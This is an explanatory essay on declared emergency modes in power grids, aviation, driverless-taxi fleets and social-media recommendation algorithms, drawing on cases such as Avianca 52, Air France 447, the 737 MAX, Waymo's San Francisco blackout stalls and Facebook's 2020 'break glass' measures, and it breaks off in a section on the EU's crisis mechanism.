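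The relays could not stop the collapse because the underlying problem was excess voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little power, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise voltage. ENTSO-E describes the event as the first blackout in continental Europe's connected grid in which generators disconnected in a cascade while voltage rose. The relays detected a real emergency within seconds but applied a fallback designed for a different one. An AI system could fail in the same way if it correctly detected a crisis but had only one prepared response.

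Once the cascade had begun, operators could not have declared an emergency in time. The break-even delay for a 90-second crisis is at most 90 seconds, even if the automatic devices are certain to fail. The EU regulation allows 15 minutes between checks for the alert state, and the manual cuts in Texas took several minutes to have much effect. A prompt order to cut off customers would not have solved the voltage problem either.

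An earlier declaration might have helped, since the gaps in voltage control existed before the first generator disconnected. But someone would have had to recognise the danger while customers still had power, and the emergency mode would have needed ways to lower voltage. It is hard to say how likely it was that both conditions would be met for a type of blackout Europe had never had. The panel recommends better monitoring, stronger operating practices and closer exchange of data, which would make an early warning more likely and reduce the need for one.

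Declared procedures became useful again after the collapse. The European Union's *Network code on electricity emergency and restoration* treats restoration as a separate state, in which all work aims to get the grid running again and keep it secure. Power Peak Digest reports that some early attempts to restart the grid without outside power failed and some lines tripped repeatedly. Portugal's transmission system was fully back at 12:22 a.m. and Spain's at 4 a.m., so recovery took several hundred times as long as the collapse.

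### Emergencies that last hours or days

Declarations are most useful when people can foresee an emergency. During the same cold spell in 2021, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid north of Texas, emailed its members on a Sunday morning that a level 1 alert would begin at 5 a.m. on Monday, giving them more than 19 hours to prepare. SPP declared level 2 at 7:22 a.m. on Monday and level 3 at 10:08 a.m., and began cutting off customers at 12:04 p.m. No relay could have given that notice, because the grid's frequency on Sunday morning contained no information about Monday's weather.

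Operators may also act differently when they know a neighbouring grid is in an emergency. SPP was importing power over lines in the grid run by the Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO). By 4:17 a.m. on Monday, those lines were so congested that MISO could have restricted the imports. Its operators knew that SPP and Texas were in trouble, so they worked with a third grid to relieve the congestion instead, and did not restrict the imports until 7:30 a.m.

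SPP had to cut off customers for a total of four hours and 20 minutes, compared with nearly three days in Texas. Its alerts can explain only part of the difference, because SPP imported more than 6,000 MW at its peak, while Texas's links to its neighbours could bring in little more than 1,000 MW.

People also influence the first seconds of an emergency, but only by choosing the devices' settings in advance. Dy Liacco gave operators this job in 1967. In Texas, these settings were the two frequency thresholds and the nine-minute delay, and operators had to work within them that night.

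## What happens in aviation when an emergency is not declared or is detected wrongly?

If a crew does not declare an emergency, controllers may handle the flight as routine until it is too late to help. Crews have also lost aircraft that could still fly, either because detection was faulty or because they did not understand a correct warning. An airliner's warning systems mostly alert the pilots and leave the response to them, whereas power grid relays act on their own in the first seconds of an emergency.

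### How a warning leads to a checklist

Manufacturers and airlines write a procedure for each fault they can foresee, and pilots rehearse the most common ones. In *Factors Affecting the Use of Emergency and Abnormal Checklists*, Burian (2014) examined 11 sets of checklists for five types of airliner. The checklists cover abnormal situations, in which the crew has to act to keep the aircraft's systems in acceptable condition, and emergencies, in which the crew has to protect people or the aircraft from a serious hazard.

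If a sensor detects low hydraulic pressure, for example, a message appears in the cockpit. The pilots look for the checklist with the same title, or a screen displays it. A short statement at the top helps them confirm that the checklist fits the problem. They work through the steps, skipping any that do not apply and leaving some for the approach and landing. If there is no time to read the checklist first, they do the first steps from memory.

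Responding correctly depends on choosing the right checklist. The handbooks Burian examined each contained 162 to 383 checklists, of which 35 to 76 were "un-alerted". No cockpit alert leads to these, so pilots have to recognise the condition themselves and remember that a checklist exists. Aircraft alerts identify faults that engineers foresaw, unlike novelty detectors in machine learning, which flag anything unusual.

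Some types of alert are usually false. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) cites a count of 200 false cargo-smoke alarms for every real one between 1994 and 1999. Diverting for a false alarm may mean landing at an unfamiliar airport, and passengers can get hurt in an evacuation, but a crew that ignores a real alarm may die.

### Where written procedures fall short

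Burian and colleagues also reviewed 107 reports that pilots had filed about emergencies and abnormal situations. Crews had handled 19 of 22 "textbook" emergencies well, but only 6 of the other 85. Textbook emergencies generally involved a single fault that pilots had practised handling and that had a good checklist. Pilots tend to file reports when something has gone wrong, so these figures do not show how often crews cope across all emergencies. Part of the difference also follows from the definition of a textbook emergency, since a good checklist should make success more likely.

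The individual reports give better evidence of why procedures fail. For example, a procedure could be correct in the air but wrong on the ground. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) describes one report in which a crew lost hydraulic power while taxiing and tried a checklist written only for use in flight. The aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. On another aircraft, the smoke checklist included turning off a fan that was the main source of equipment cooling while the aircraft was on the ground, which could cause overheating.

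An emergency can also involve more faults than the crew has time to handle. In 1988, a Boeing 737 lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage at 24,000 feet. The crew estimated that they completed all or much of 17 checklists in the 13 minutes before landing, largely from memory. One crew member had time to consult the printed checklists only twice.

Adding checklists would make the handbook harder to search, and stress makes searching even harder. Burian and colleagues explain that stress narrows attention and reduces how much people can hold in mind. A short checklist may leave out a consequence for landing that a stressed pilot will forget, but a long one takes attention away from flying.

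Finishing a checklist can also give pilots false confidence. Burian and Barshi found that many treated the flight as normal afterward, even though the fault might still affect the landing.

Training does not fully prepare pilots to recognise an emergency. In a simulator, crews often face one fault after another, and the instructor resets the machine before they have dealt with all the consequences. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2015) reports tests of airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, which found that routine drills do not teach pilots to recognise an emergency. In *Effects of Startle and Surprise* (Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues, 2024), pilots said that simulators seldom surprise them, because they expect something to go wrong and sometimes know what it will be.

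Newer experiments help explain why practice with surprises might matter. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 26 pilots who flew eight simulated scenarios while sorting spoken numbers into odd and even. Pilots who reported being more startled, for example by a sudden loud noise, sorted the numbers more slowly. Surprise, meaning a mismatch with what they had expected, had no significant effect. Flight Safety Foundation's *Managing the Unexpected* describes another simulator study, of 16 pilots, in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed readings. Test pilots differ from airline pilots in many ways, so practice with unusual faults may be only part of the reason.

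Improvisation may help when no procedure fits. General Aviation News (2025) describes interviews with 18 pilots who survived real emergencies. Improvisation and knowledge of the aircraft's systems stood out in their accounts, alongside training. But researchers could interview only survivors, and some pilots who died may have improvised just as much.

### What a declaration changes

When an in-flight emergency requires immediate action, US pilots can break a flight rule without declaring the emergency first. Section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets the pilot in command deviate from any rule in Part 91, the general rules for flying, but only as far as the emergency requires. A pilot who departs from a controller's clearance in doing so must tell controllers as soon as possible and get a new clearance,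 according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

A declaration mainly changes what other people do. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991) describes controllers' duties. A pilot in distress should begin the call with "mayday", preferably three times, and a pilot with an urgent but less serious problem should use "pan-pan". Controllers must then give the flight maximum assistance and pass the information to everyone who needs it. They have the same duties if they decide on their own that an emergency exists.

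Even so, some pilots are reluctant to declare an emergency. Burian and Barshi describe a crew that lost both generators, the autopilot and the main flight instruments, could not hold its assigned heading, and still saw no need to declare one. Other pilots worried about reports to the regulator or punishment by their employer. FAA officials told the NTSB that a declaration leads to questions and a written report, but not to unwarranted action against the pilot. Even the questions and the report can deter a pilot who expects to land normally in a few minutes.

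### Avianca flight 52

On 25 January 1990, bad weather delayed flights into New York's Kennedy airport. Controllers put Avianca flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, into holding patterns three times, for a total of 77 minutes. At about 8:45 p.m., the first officer told a controller that the crew thought they needed "priority", and soon added that they could hold for only five more minutes. When the controller asked about the alternate airport, the first officer said it was Boston, but that they would run out of fuel.

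A second controller had been listening, but began telephoning the next control unit just as the first officer gave that last answer. The second controller told the unit that the flight could hold for five more minutes. Controllers cleared the flight towards Kennedy within a minute, but then handled it routinely and had it fly a full circle to leave space for other aircraft. In the cockpit, the flight engineer said, "they are giving us priority."

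At 9:23 p.m., after a poorly flown approach in shifting winds, the crew abandoned the landing. The captain told the first officer to tell the controllers they were in an emergency. The first officer instead confirmed the new heading and added that they were running out of fuel. The captain then asked twice whether the controllers knew, and each time the first officer said yes. When a controller asked whether they had enough fuel for a route that would take them 15 miles north-east, the first officer answered, "I guess so thank you very much." The engines began to fail at 9:32 p.m., and the aircraft crashed about two minutes later, killing 73 of the 158 people on board.

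The crew had detected the fuel shortage, though late. The captain had decided to declare an emergency, but the declaration never reached the controllers. His limited English probably made it hard to check what the first officer was saying. The NTSB thought the crash might already have been inevitable by then. A declaration at 8:46 p.m. would have had a much better chance of preventing it. The aircraft was then 39 nautical miles from Kennedy and had about 46 minutes before its engines started to fail. Flying straight there at its assigned speed would have taken 13 minutes. The approach required a longer route, but the flight took 36 minutes to reach the point where it abandoned its first landing attempt. A quicker attempt would have left more fuel for a second.

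The word "priority" caused part of the confusion. Boeing advised crews flying with little fuel to request priority, and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors left Boeing's training thinking that "priority" meant the same as "emergency". Controllers said they would do their best for a flight that requested priority, but that only words such as "mayday" or "emergency" required a specific response.

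NTSB members disagreed about how to divide the blame. The majority listed a lack of standard terms for low fuel as a contributing factor. Christopher Hart objected that "mayday" and "emergency" were already standard terms and that the crew had failed to use them. The board found that the controllers had acted properly, but another member, Jim Burnett, voted against the report because it did not deal adequately with their role. The tower controller, for example, had not passed on the remark about running out of fuel.

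Hart was right that the words existed, but a system that relies on one word will miss emergencies whenever a tired crew uses another. A controller could also have asked how many minutes of fuel remained. After the crash, the FAA had its controllers briefed on the need to communicate thoroughly with pilots. The NTSB also recommended that flight manuals give the fuel levels at which a crew should request emergency handling, which would make the decision depend less on the crew's discretion and more on a rule. Since 2012, international rules have required crews to declare a fuel mayday when they expect to land with less than their final reserve, typically 30 minutes of fuel for a jet.

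### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked its pitot tubes, the probes used to measure airspeed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the flight control system rejected the bad data, as designed. The autopilot disconnected, and the controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer prevented the pilots from raising the nose so far that the aircraft would stall, meaning its wings would lose much of their lift.

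AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) describes how the captain left the cockpit shortly before the first fault, with two copilots at the controls. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled, and it hit the sea within four and a half minutes of that fault.

BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concluded that the Air France crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and never recognised the stall. The procedure was fairly simple, because a known nose angle and engine setting will keep an aircraft at a safe speed. But no alert prompted crews to use the unreliable-airspeed checklists that Burian later examined, and the Air France crew also had to identify the condition themselves. Their screens listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the protections, but did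 not clearly show that the airspeeds disagreed.

A second check for bad data then made things worse. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed fell so low that the computers treated the readings used for the warning as invalid. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. The crew could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

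The computers on Air France Flight 447 correctly detected a fault in their data within seconds. They then handed control to the pilots, with less protection against pilot error. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, the copilots had not trained in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. A mayday call could not have helped much, because controllers on the ground had no time to diagnose the stall. The crew needed a clear statement of what the computers had detected, and practice in responding to it.

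### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a flight control function called MCAS acted on false data without detecting that anything was wrong. MCAS lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time and did not compare them. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the sensor in use gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

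MCAS controlled the stabiliser, the movable part of the tail. The checklist for a runaway stabiliser called for switching off its motor. A different Lion Air crew had done this on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, and the false reading set off other warnings, which made the problem harder to identify. The Ethiopian crew knew about the first crash and switched off the motor, but then apparently could not move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. They restored power to the motor, and MCAS acted again.

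Burian and colleagues had described similar problems years before. In 1996, a blocked pitot tube sent false airspeeds to a Boeing 757's autopilot, and the autopilot raised the nose while the engines went to very low power. The crew agreed that the backup airspeed indicator was correct but never used it to fly by hand, and the aircraft crashed. In 1991, an automatic system on an MD-81 increased power to both ice-damaged engines, which contributed to their failure. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew the system existed.

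Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors shows that one is wrong but not which one. A third sensor allows a majority vote, but only if most of the sensors still work. On the Air France flight, ice blocked at least two of the three pitot tubes at about the same time.

Regulators also made a declaration for the entire fleet. China grounded its 737 MAX aircraft the day after the second crash, and the US did so two days later. Most of those aircraft had working sensors, so a check of their own data would have shown no fault. The evidence of a shared flaw came from comparing the two crashes, which only someone outside the aircraft could do.

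### Clearing the sky on 11 September 2001

The FAA can also restrict traffic across the whole country. One way is a ground stop, which keeps aircraft from taking off but does not affect those already in the air. The FAA tried this for Kennedy airport on the day of the Avianca crash. Its traffic managers had planned for 33 arrivals an hour, although the FAA's own standards gave a maximum of 23 or 24 for the runways and weather that day. The NTSB found that they stopped departures too late and for too short a time to prevent the build-up of traffic. By then, many long-distance flights were already on their way.

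On 11 September 2001, the FAA stopped departures nationwide at about 9:25 a.m., after hijackers flew two airliners into the World Trade Center. Controllers in New York had already closed their airspace. All four hijacked aircraft had taken off by then, so the ground stop could only guard against attacks using other aircraft. At about 9:42 a.m., after a third aircraft hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney at the FAA's command centre in Virginia ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport.

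It was Sliney's first day as national operations manager. Transportation secretary Norman Mineta later testified that he had given a similar order, but the 9/11 Commission credited Sliney with the decision. US law puts the FAA in charge of the country's airspace, and pilots must follow controllers' instructions except in an emergency, so the order required no new powers. About 4,500 aircraft landed without an accident, and the sky was clear of civilian traffic by about 12:15 p.m., roughly two and a half hours after the order.

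Nobody had rehearsed this exact operation, and the 9/11 Commission called Sliney's order unprecedented. The US and Canada had grounded civilian aircraft for up to 12 hours in three Cold War exercises between 1960 and 1962, but the airlines knew the dates in advance and could plan around them. The order's success probably owed more to ordinary practice than to those exercises, because controllers divert flights and pilots land at unplanned airports whenever the weather is bad. The order was also simple enough to pass on by radio, and it let controllers and pilots choose a suitable runway.

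The shutdown took much longer to end than to start. Commercial flights began to return on 13 September under new security rules, but Washington's Reagan National Airport stayed closed until October.

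## How have declared modes worked for AI systems already in use?

Companies have changed the behaviour of a whole taxi fleet or news feed within hours or days when they chose to, but officials have usually had to ask them. In the two best-documented cases, the company running the AI systems declared the mode itself, and critics thought one company started its mode too late and the other ended it too early. California and the European Union now let officials start an emergency mode themselves, but neither is publicly known to have used this power.

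### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

The substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune. In a filing to California's utilities commission, Waymo said the outage peaked between noon and 11 p.m. and that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area for at least part of that time.

The cars detected dark traffic lights themselves and had a rule for crossing, but a car that was unsure could first ask a remote worker to confirm. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the worker does not drive the car but can signal the safest action, and the car then normally goes ahead. Waymo had introduced the check as a precaution early in its service. It had worked in smaller outages, but on 20 December the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

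An invented example shows how a check can work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose each car in the blackout area drives for 30 minutes between requests, and 20 remote workers take one minute to answer each request, so together they can answer 1,200 an hour. If the outage affects 200 cars, they send at most 400 requests an hour and rarely have to wait. If it affects 800 cars, they could send 1,600, so a queue grows until about 200 cars are stopped. The 600 still moving then send 1,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the workers can answer. Each stopped car waits about 10 minutes. With 10 workers instead of 20, about 500 cars would be stopped, for about 50 minutes each.

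In January 2026, Waymo representative Jack Stoddard declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). At a city hearing in March, the company also would not disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars (SFCTA, 2026).

Waymo's figure of more than 7,000 dark signals crossed is consistent with the city's figures on stalled cars that night. SFCTA counted more than 1,500 stalled cars, but only 829 cars were in the area, so this is probably a count of stops. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that city officials at the March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. That is about two long stops per car, and one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some stops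 may have had causes other than the dark signals, such as traffic.

A stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. Stanford CIS pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company whose software and remote staff treat each car separately.

The city also reported that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that first responders did so at least twice. It said Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from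 cars had also slowed its answers to the hotline, which officials needed to report the larger problem.

### Who stopped the cars, and when

Mayor Daniel Lurie bypassed the hotline and texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). He kept texting over the next three hours, and also phoned to ask that the cars leave the road immediately. Two days later, he told reporters that Waymo had complied.

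Waymo does not mention the call in its account and attributes the pause to the length of the outage and the city's advice to stay off the streets. Both accounts can be true. Whatever the reason, the mayor had no legal power to order the pause, and the company had published no trigger for one. Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having problems. He blamed an "operational management failure" rather than the cars' software, because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. In an earthquake, he added, thousands of stopped robotaxis could block the roads.

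Koopman is probably right that the pause came late. By Waymo's own dates, the peak of the outage had begun almost six hours before the mayor's text about the fire engine. Stopping earlier would also have been easier, because cars can park more easily before the streets fill up. But it would have taken away an option for people who needed a ride home when the city's light rail and the regional trains had also cut service. "As soon as cars have problems" would also be a poor trigger for a fleet in which some car has a problem every day.

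The number of unanswered requests would have been a better trigger. Waymo could count them centrally, and a long queue across one part of the city is hard to explain without a shared cause. A rule could have stopped new trips in an area once the queue passed a set length, without a call from the mayor or any knowledge of the power grid. The trigger would have been built from the cars' own reports, as at a fusion centre.

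Waymo attributed the problem to the backlog of requests, but lost connections may also have contributed. The blackout knocked out mobile networks too, and experts told Axios they suspected that cars had lost contact with the remote staff. If this contributed, hiring more staff would not have solved the whole problem, and an order to park might not have reached every car.

### A mode that makes cars less cautious

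Waymo's main remedy was to send its cars information about regional power cuts. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a director of product management, said the company could now message the fleet during an outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo also said it had given its hotline staff more training and set up a system for ranking problems by urgency.

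The outage message is a small declared mode, and Waymo declares it. Unlike a trading halt or a grounding, it makes the systems less cautious by removing a check. That suits a crisis in which hesitation caused most of the harm. Its safety depends on how often the remote staff, when asked, had told a car to wait. If they almost always confirmed the car's choice, the check added little, but if they often corrected it, cars will now make some of the mistakes the staff would have caught.

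The mode keeps one safeguard. A car must still detect for itself that the light is dark, so a false message should change little at a junction where the lights are working.

### California's emergency geofencing messages

Since 1 July 2026, section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code has let police officers, dispatchers and other first responders send road-closure orders to driverless-car companies, a power that Lurie lacked in December. The law calls these orders emergency geofencing messages. Its text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024), does not require a superior to approve a message and sets no maximum area or duration. The initial period need only reflect "a reasonable assessment of the emergency".

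Before sending messages, an official must notify the company, which then has 30 business days to explain how to send them. Companies must also run a hotline for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds. The person who answers must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved as the official directs. If the December blackout happened again, the hotline may matter more than the geofencing, because dispatchers spent much of that evening on hold.

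The geofencing rule gives a company two minutes to order its cars out of an area. The section sets no deadline for the cars to leave, though people often describe the two minutes that way. An early draft from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *Express Terms*, was stricter. It defined an "avoidance area" as a place where driverless cars could not operate until the agency that had sent the message allowed them back. Commenters objected that this went beyond the statute. The department agreed, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, and changed the definition. The final regulation, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, defines an avoidance area as one that a manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave or avoid.

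| Text | What must happen | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Code, section 38751 | Within two minutes, the company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | When the stated period ends, unless an official extends it |
| DMV's draft definition | No driverless car operates in the area | When the agency that sent the message allows travel to resume |
| DMV's final definition | The company directs its fleet to leave or avoid the area | When the stated period ends, unless an official extends it |
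| DMV's press release, April 2026 | Cars inside must leave and no others may enter | When the incident is over |

The press release is closer to the abandoned draft than to the final definition. It is a summary for the public and does not change the law, but the California DMV also controls the permits of companies whose cars break the restriction. A company that sends its order within 90 seconds has met the two-minute duty even if one of its cars then sits in the area for an hour, though it could still have to explain that car to the DMV.

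The gap matters most in a traffic jam, when a car may receive the order but be unable to obey it. A deadline for the cars themselves would have been hard to enforce fairly then, so the weaker duty is defensible. But firefighters who send a message should not assume that the street will be clear two minutes later.

The change also means that if somebody forgets to follow up, the area reopens under the final rule when the stated period runs out, even if the fire is still burning, whereas the draft would have kept it closed.

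Geofencing suits a fire or a police operation on a few streets better than a blackout across a third of a city. Officials can use it only to instruct cars to leave or avoid an area, which in December could have sent hundreds of cars through more dark junctions. An official who wanted the cars to park would have to ask through the hotline or persuade the company, as Lurie did.

There is no known public record of an emergency geofencing message. That is weak evidence that nobody has sent one, because section 38751 does not require officials or companies to publish the messages, and a message that cleared a street without trouble would be unlikely to make the news.

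### The Fourth of July and Fleet Week

The law was three days old when Waymo cars jammed San Francisco's streets again. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for fireworks. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic afterwards, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). More than 30 got stuck in the show's only parking area. One car with passengers drove over a lit firework, but nobody was hurt.

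The cars were only one cause of the gridlock. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* reports that a plan for dedicated bus lanes on one street had fallen through and that an emergency had blocked an express bus lane on another. Stephen Sherrill, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, later said the biggest problem at recent events was that the city had underestimated crowds by nearly 50%. Even so, cars that stop in a traffic lane and run down their batteries block traffic that would otherwise keep moving slowly.

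No declared mode is known to have been in use that night. Waymo said its roadside team had worked with the authorities to clear the cars, which is a response to individual cars that were already stuck. An emergency geofencing message might not have been possible yet, because a company that first received an official's notice on 1 July had until mid-August to supply the necessary information. It is also doubtful that a crowd leaving a scheduled fireworks show counts as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", though it might if an ambulance could not get through.

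Waymo's new outage mode, designed for the previous crisis, would not have helped either, because the traffic lights had not failed. In both crises, many cars needed help at the same time, so a trigger based on the number of stuck cars could have covered both.

Later that month, Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary, Toks Omishakin, about the blackout and the fireworks. "Regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough," he wrote, as quoted in KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Lurie wanted companies to prove before deployment that their cars could cope with large crowds and changed traffic patterns. According to EVwire, he also demanded that companies show they can remove disabled cars from traffic lanes quickly, reroute service in an emergency and share live data with local agencies.

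Most of these demands concern preparation. Tests and exercises would make the cars and the company more reliable regardless of who declares the emergency, or whether anyone does. They can only cover crises that someone thinks to rehearse, but a drill in which hundreds of cars request help at once would help prepare for many of them. The letter changed no rules, because the state regulates driverless cars and a mayor has little authority over them.

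A bill from Kevin Mullin, who represents part of the Bay Area in Congress, would give public officials across the country a process for closing areas to driverless cars in an emergency. It would also have the federal road-safety agency develop national emergency standards, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026). The bill included no money for training the officials who would use the process.

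San Francisco set restrictions in advance for its next large event, Fleet Week, a naval celebration with an air show in October 2026. They applied to Waymo and a rival company, Zoox, across much of the waterfront and all of the Presidio park. They included a ban on Waymo pickups and drop-offs north of Lombard Street in the Marina district (Barmann, 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). KQED's *Thinking of Taking Waymo to Fleet Week?* quotes a city transport official who said that the restrictions drew on "lessons learned" from 4 July. The city had used the same method for other events, including a music festival.

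The restrictions had most of the parts of a declared mode, but they took effect on scheduled dates rather than in response to a trigger, and they depended on consent. Before the event, ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco officials review Fleet Week plans to avoid crowd, traffic problems* (2026) reported that any restriction on Waymo would need the company's agreement. Companies have good reason to agree a month ahead, when they stand to lose a few days of trips in one district. In December, the city had to reach agreement with Waymo while the streets were already blocked.

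### The freeway order of November 2026

From 11 November, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, using a power that needed no agreement. It had found that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the finding was based on incidents in which three cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol officers hold back traffic. Waymo cars had already driven into construction zones on 18 May, and the DMV said that earlier restrictions and corrections had not stopped the problem.

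The DMV's regulations define an imminent hazard as a condition substantially likely to cause or worsen a severe injury if the department waits to finish an investigation before restricting operations. The department can therefore act within days, before it has complete evidence. The order applied to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

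Waymo then stopped driving on all US freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas. Three of those five, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, are outside the California DMV's authority.

The order was a declaration that changed the behaviour of a whole fleet. It addressed a danger from the cars themselves, unlike an emergency mode for an outside crisis. It most resembles the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX. In both cases the evidence came from comparing several incidents, and the restriction covered vehicles that had shown no fault. The cars' self-detection had failed, since they drove into places that cones and officers had closed off.

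The order also has no set duration, unlike a geofencing message, and stays in force until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. That is sensible for a fault in the cars' software, which lasts until someone fixes it, but it would make little sense for a blackout or a fire, because the company cannot fix the cause.

### Facebook's "break glass" measures

Recommendation algorithms, which choose and order the posts people see on social media, affect far more people than driverless taxis do, and outsiders can rarely observe a change in them. Their best-known emergency mode dates from the US election of November 2020.

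Before the vote, Facebook (now Meta) prepared temporary measures that its staff called "break glass" options, after the glass over a fire alarm. That October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the measures included slowing the spread of viral posts, and that the company had developed some of them for countries at risk of violence, such as Sri Lanka and Myanmar. This was a declared mode with a discretionary trigger. Facebook's executives decided when to declare it, and they could change what users across the country saw without asking any official.

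They used it in the days after the election, as false claims of fraud spread. According to the *New York Times*, Facebook already scored publishers internally on the quality of their journalism, but the score normally had little influence on the feed. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, agreed to give it more weight. Mainstream outlets such as CNN and NPR then became more visible, and highly partisan pages less so.

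The system would have had trouble detecting this problem itself. The algorithm ranked posts partly by how likely people were to react to them, and false claims about a stolen election drew plenty of reactions. A monitor that tracked clicks and comments could have shown the system working unusually well. A person had to read the posts and decide that popularity had become a bad basis for ranking them.

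The best evidence that the measures worked came from a dispute about another experiment. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), a study done with Meta, compared two versions of the feed for three months from late September 2020. One group of users kept the usual algorithm, while the other saw the newest posts first. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was over two-thirds higher in the newest-first feed. Many readers took this to mean that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

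Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the emergency measures began partway through the experiment and affected the group that kept the algorithm. The experiment had therefore compared the newest-first feed with an algorithm that was in emergency mode for part of the time. They used separate data on which links Facebook users had seen, and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after the measures began.

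Guess and colleagues stood by their results in a published reply, noting that their paper had already warned that the findings might have differed with another version of the algorithm or at another time. That is a fair defence of the experiment, which measured the feeds people actually had. But it does not support the wider reading of the results, since few readers would have known how much the algorithm had changed.

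A rough calculation suggests how much the dispute matters. If the newest-first feed had 69% more untrustworthy content than the algorithm's feed, and the emergency measures cut the algorithm's share by 24% throughout the experiment, the gap without the measures would have been about 28%. The measures covered only part of the three months, so the true correction is probably smaller. The calculation also assumes that the measures had no effect on the newest-first feed, which may not be quite right.

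The 24% figure also has limits, because it compares the weeks before and after the change, and the news changed in those weeks too. People may have read less from partisan sites once the campaign was over. Facebook kept no group of users on the old algorithm for comparison. By contrast, the US introduced single-share trading halts in stages, so shares with halts could be compared with shares that didn't have them yet. Facebook could have withheld the measures from a small random group, though that would have meant knowingly showing those people more false claims. Still, the fall is large and in the direction the measures were designed to produce.

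Facebook was criticized as much for ending the mode as for using it. It switched off many of the measures within weeks of the election and had to restore some on 6 January 2021, when rioters stormed the US Capitol. Frances Haugen, a former employee who released internal documents, accused the company of ending the measures for the sake of growth. Facebook replied that it had relied on evidence about the level of risk and had kept some restrictions in place. Outsiders could not easily tell who was right, because the company had not published the conditions for ending the mode.

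### The European Union's crisis mechanism

EU officials can demand measures like Facebook's under Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Legislators added the article during the final negotiations, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

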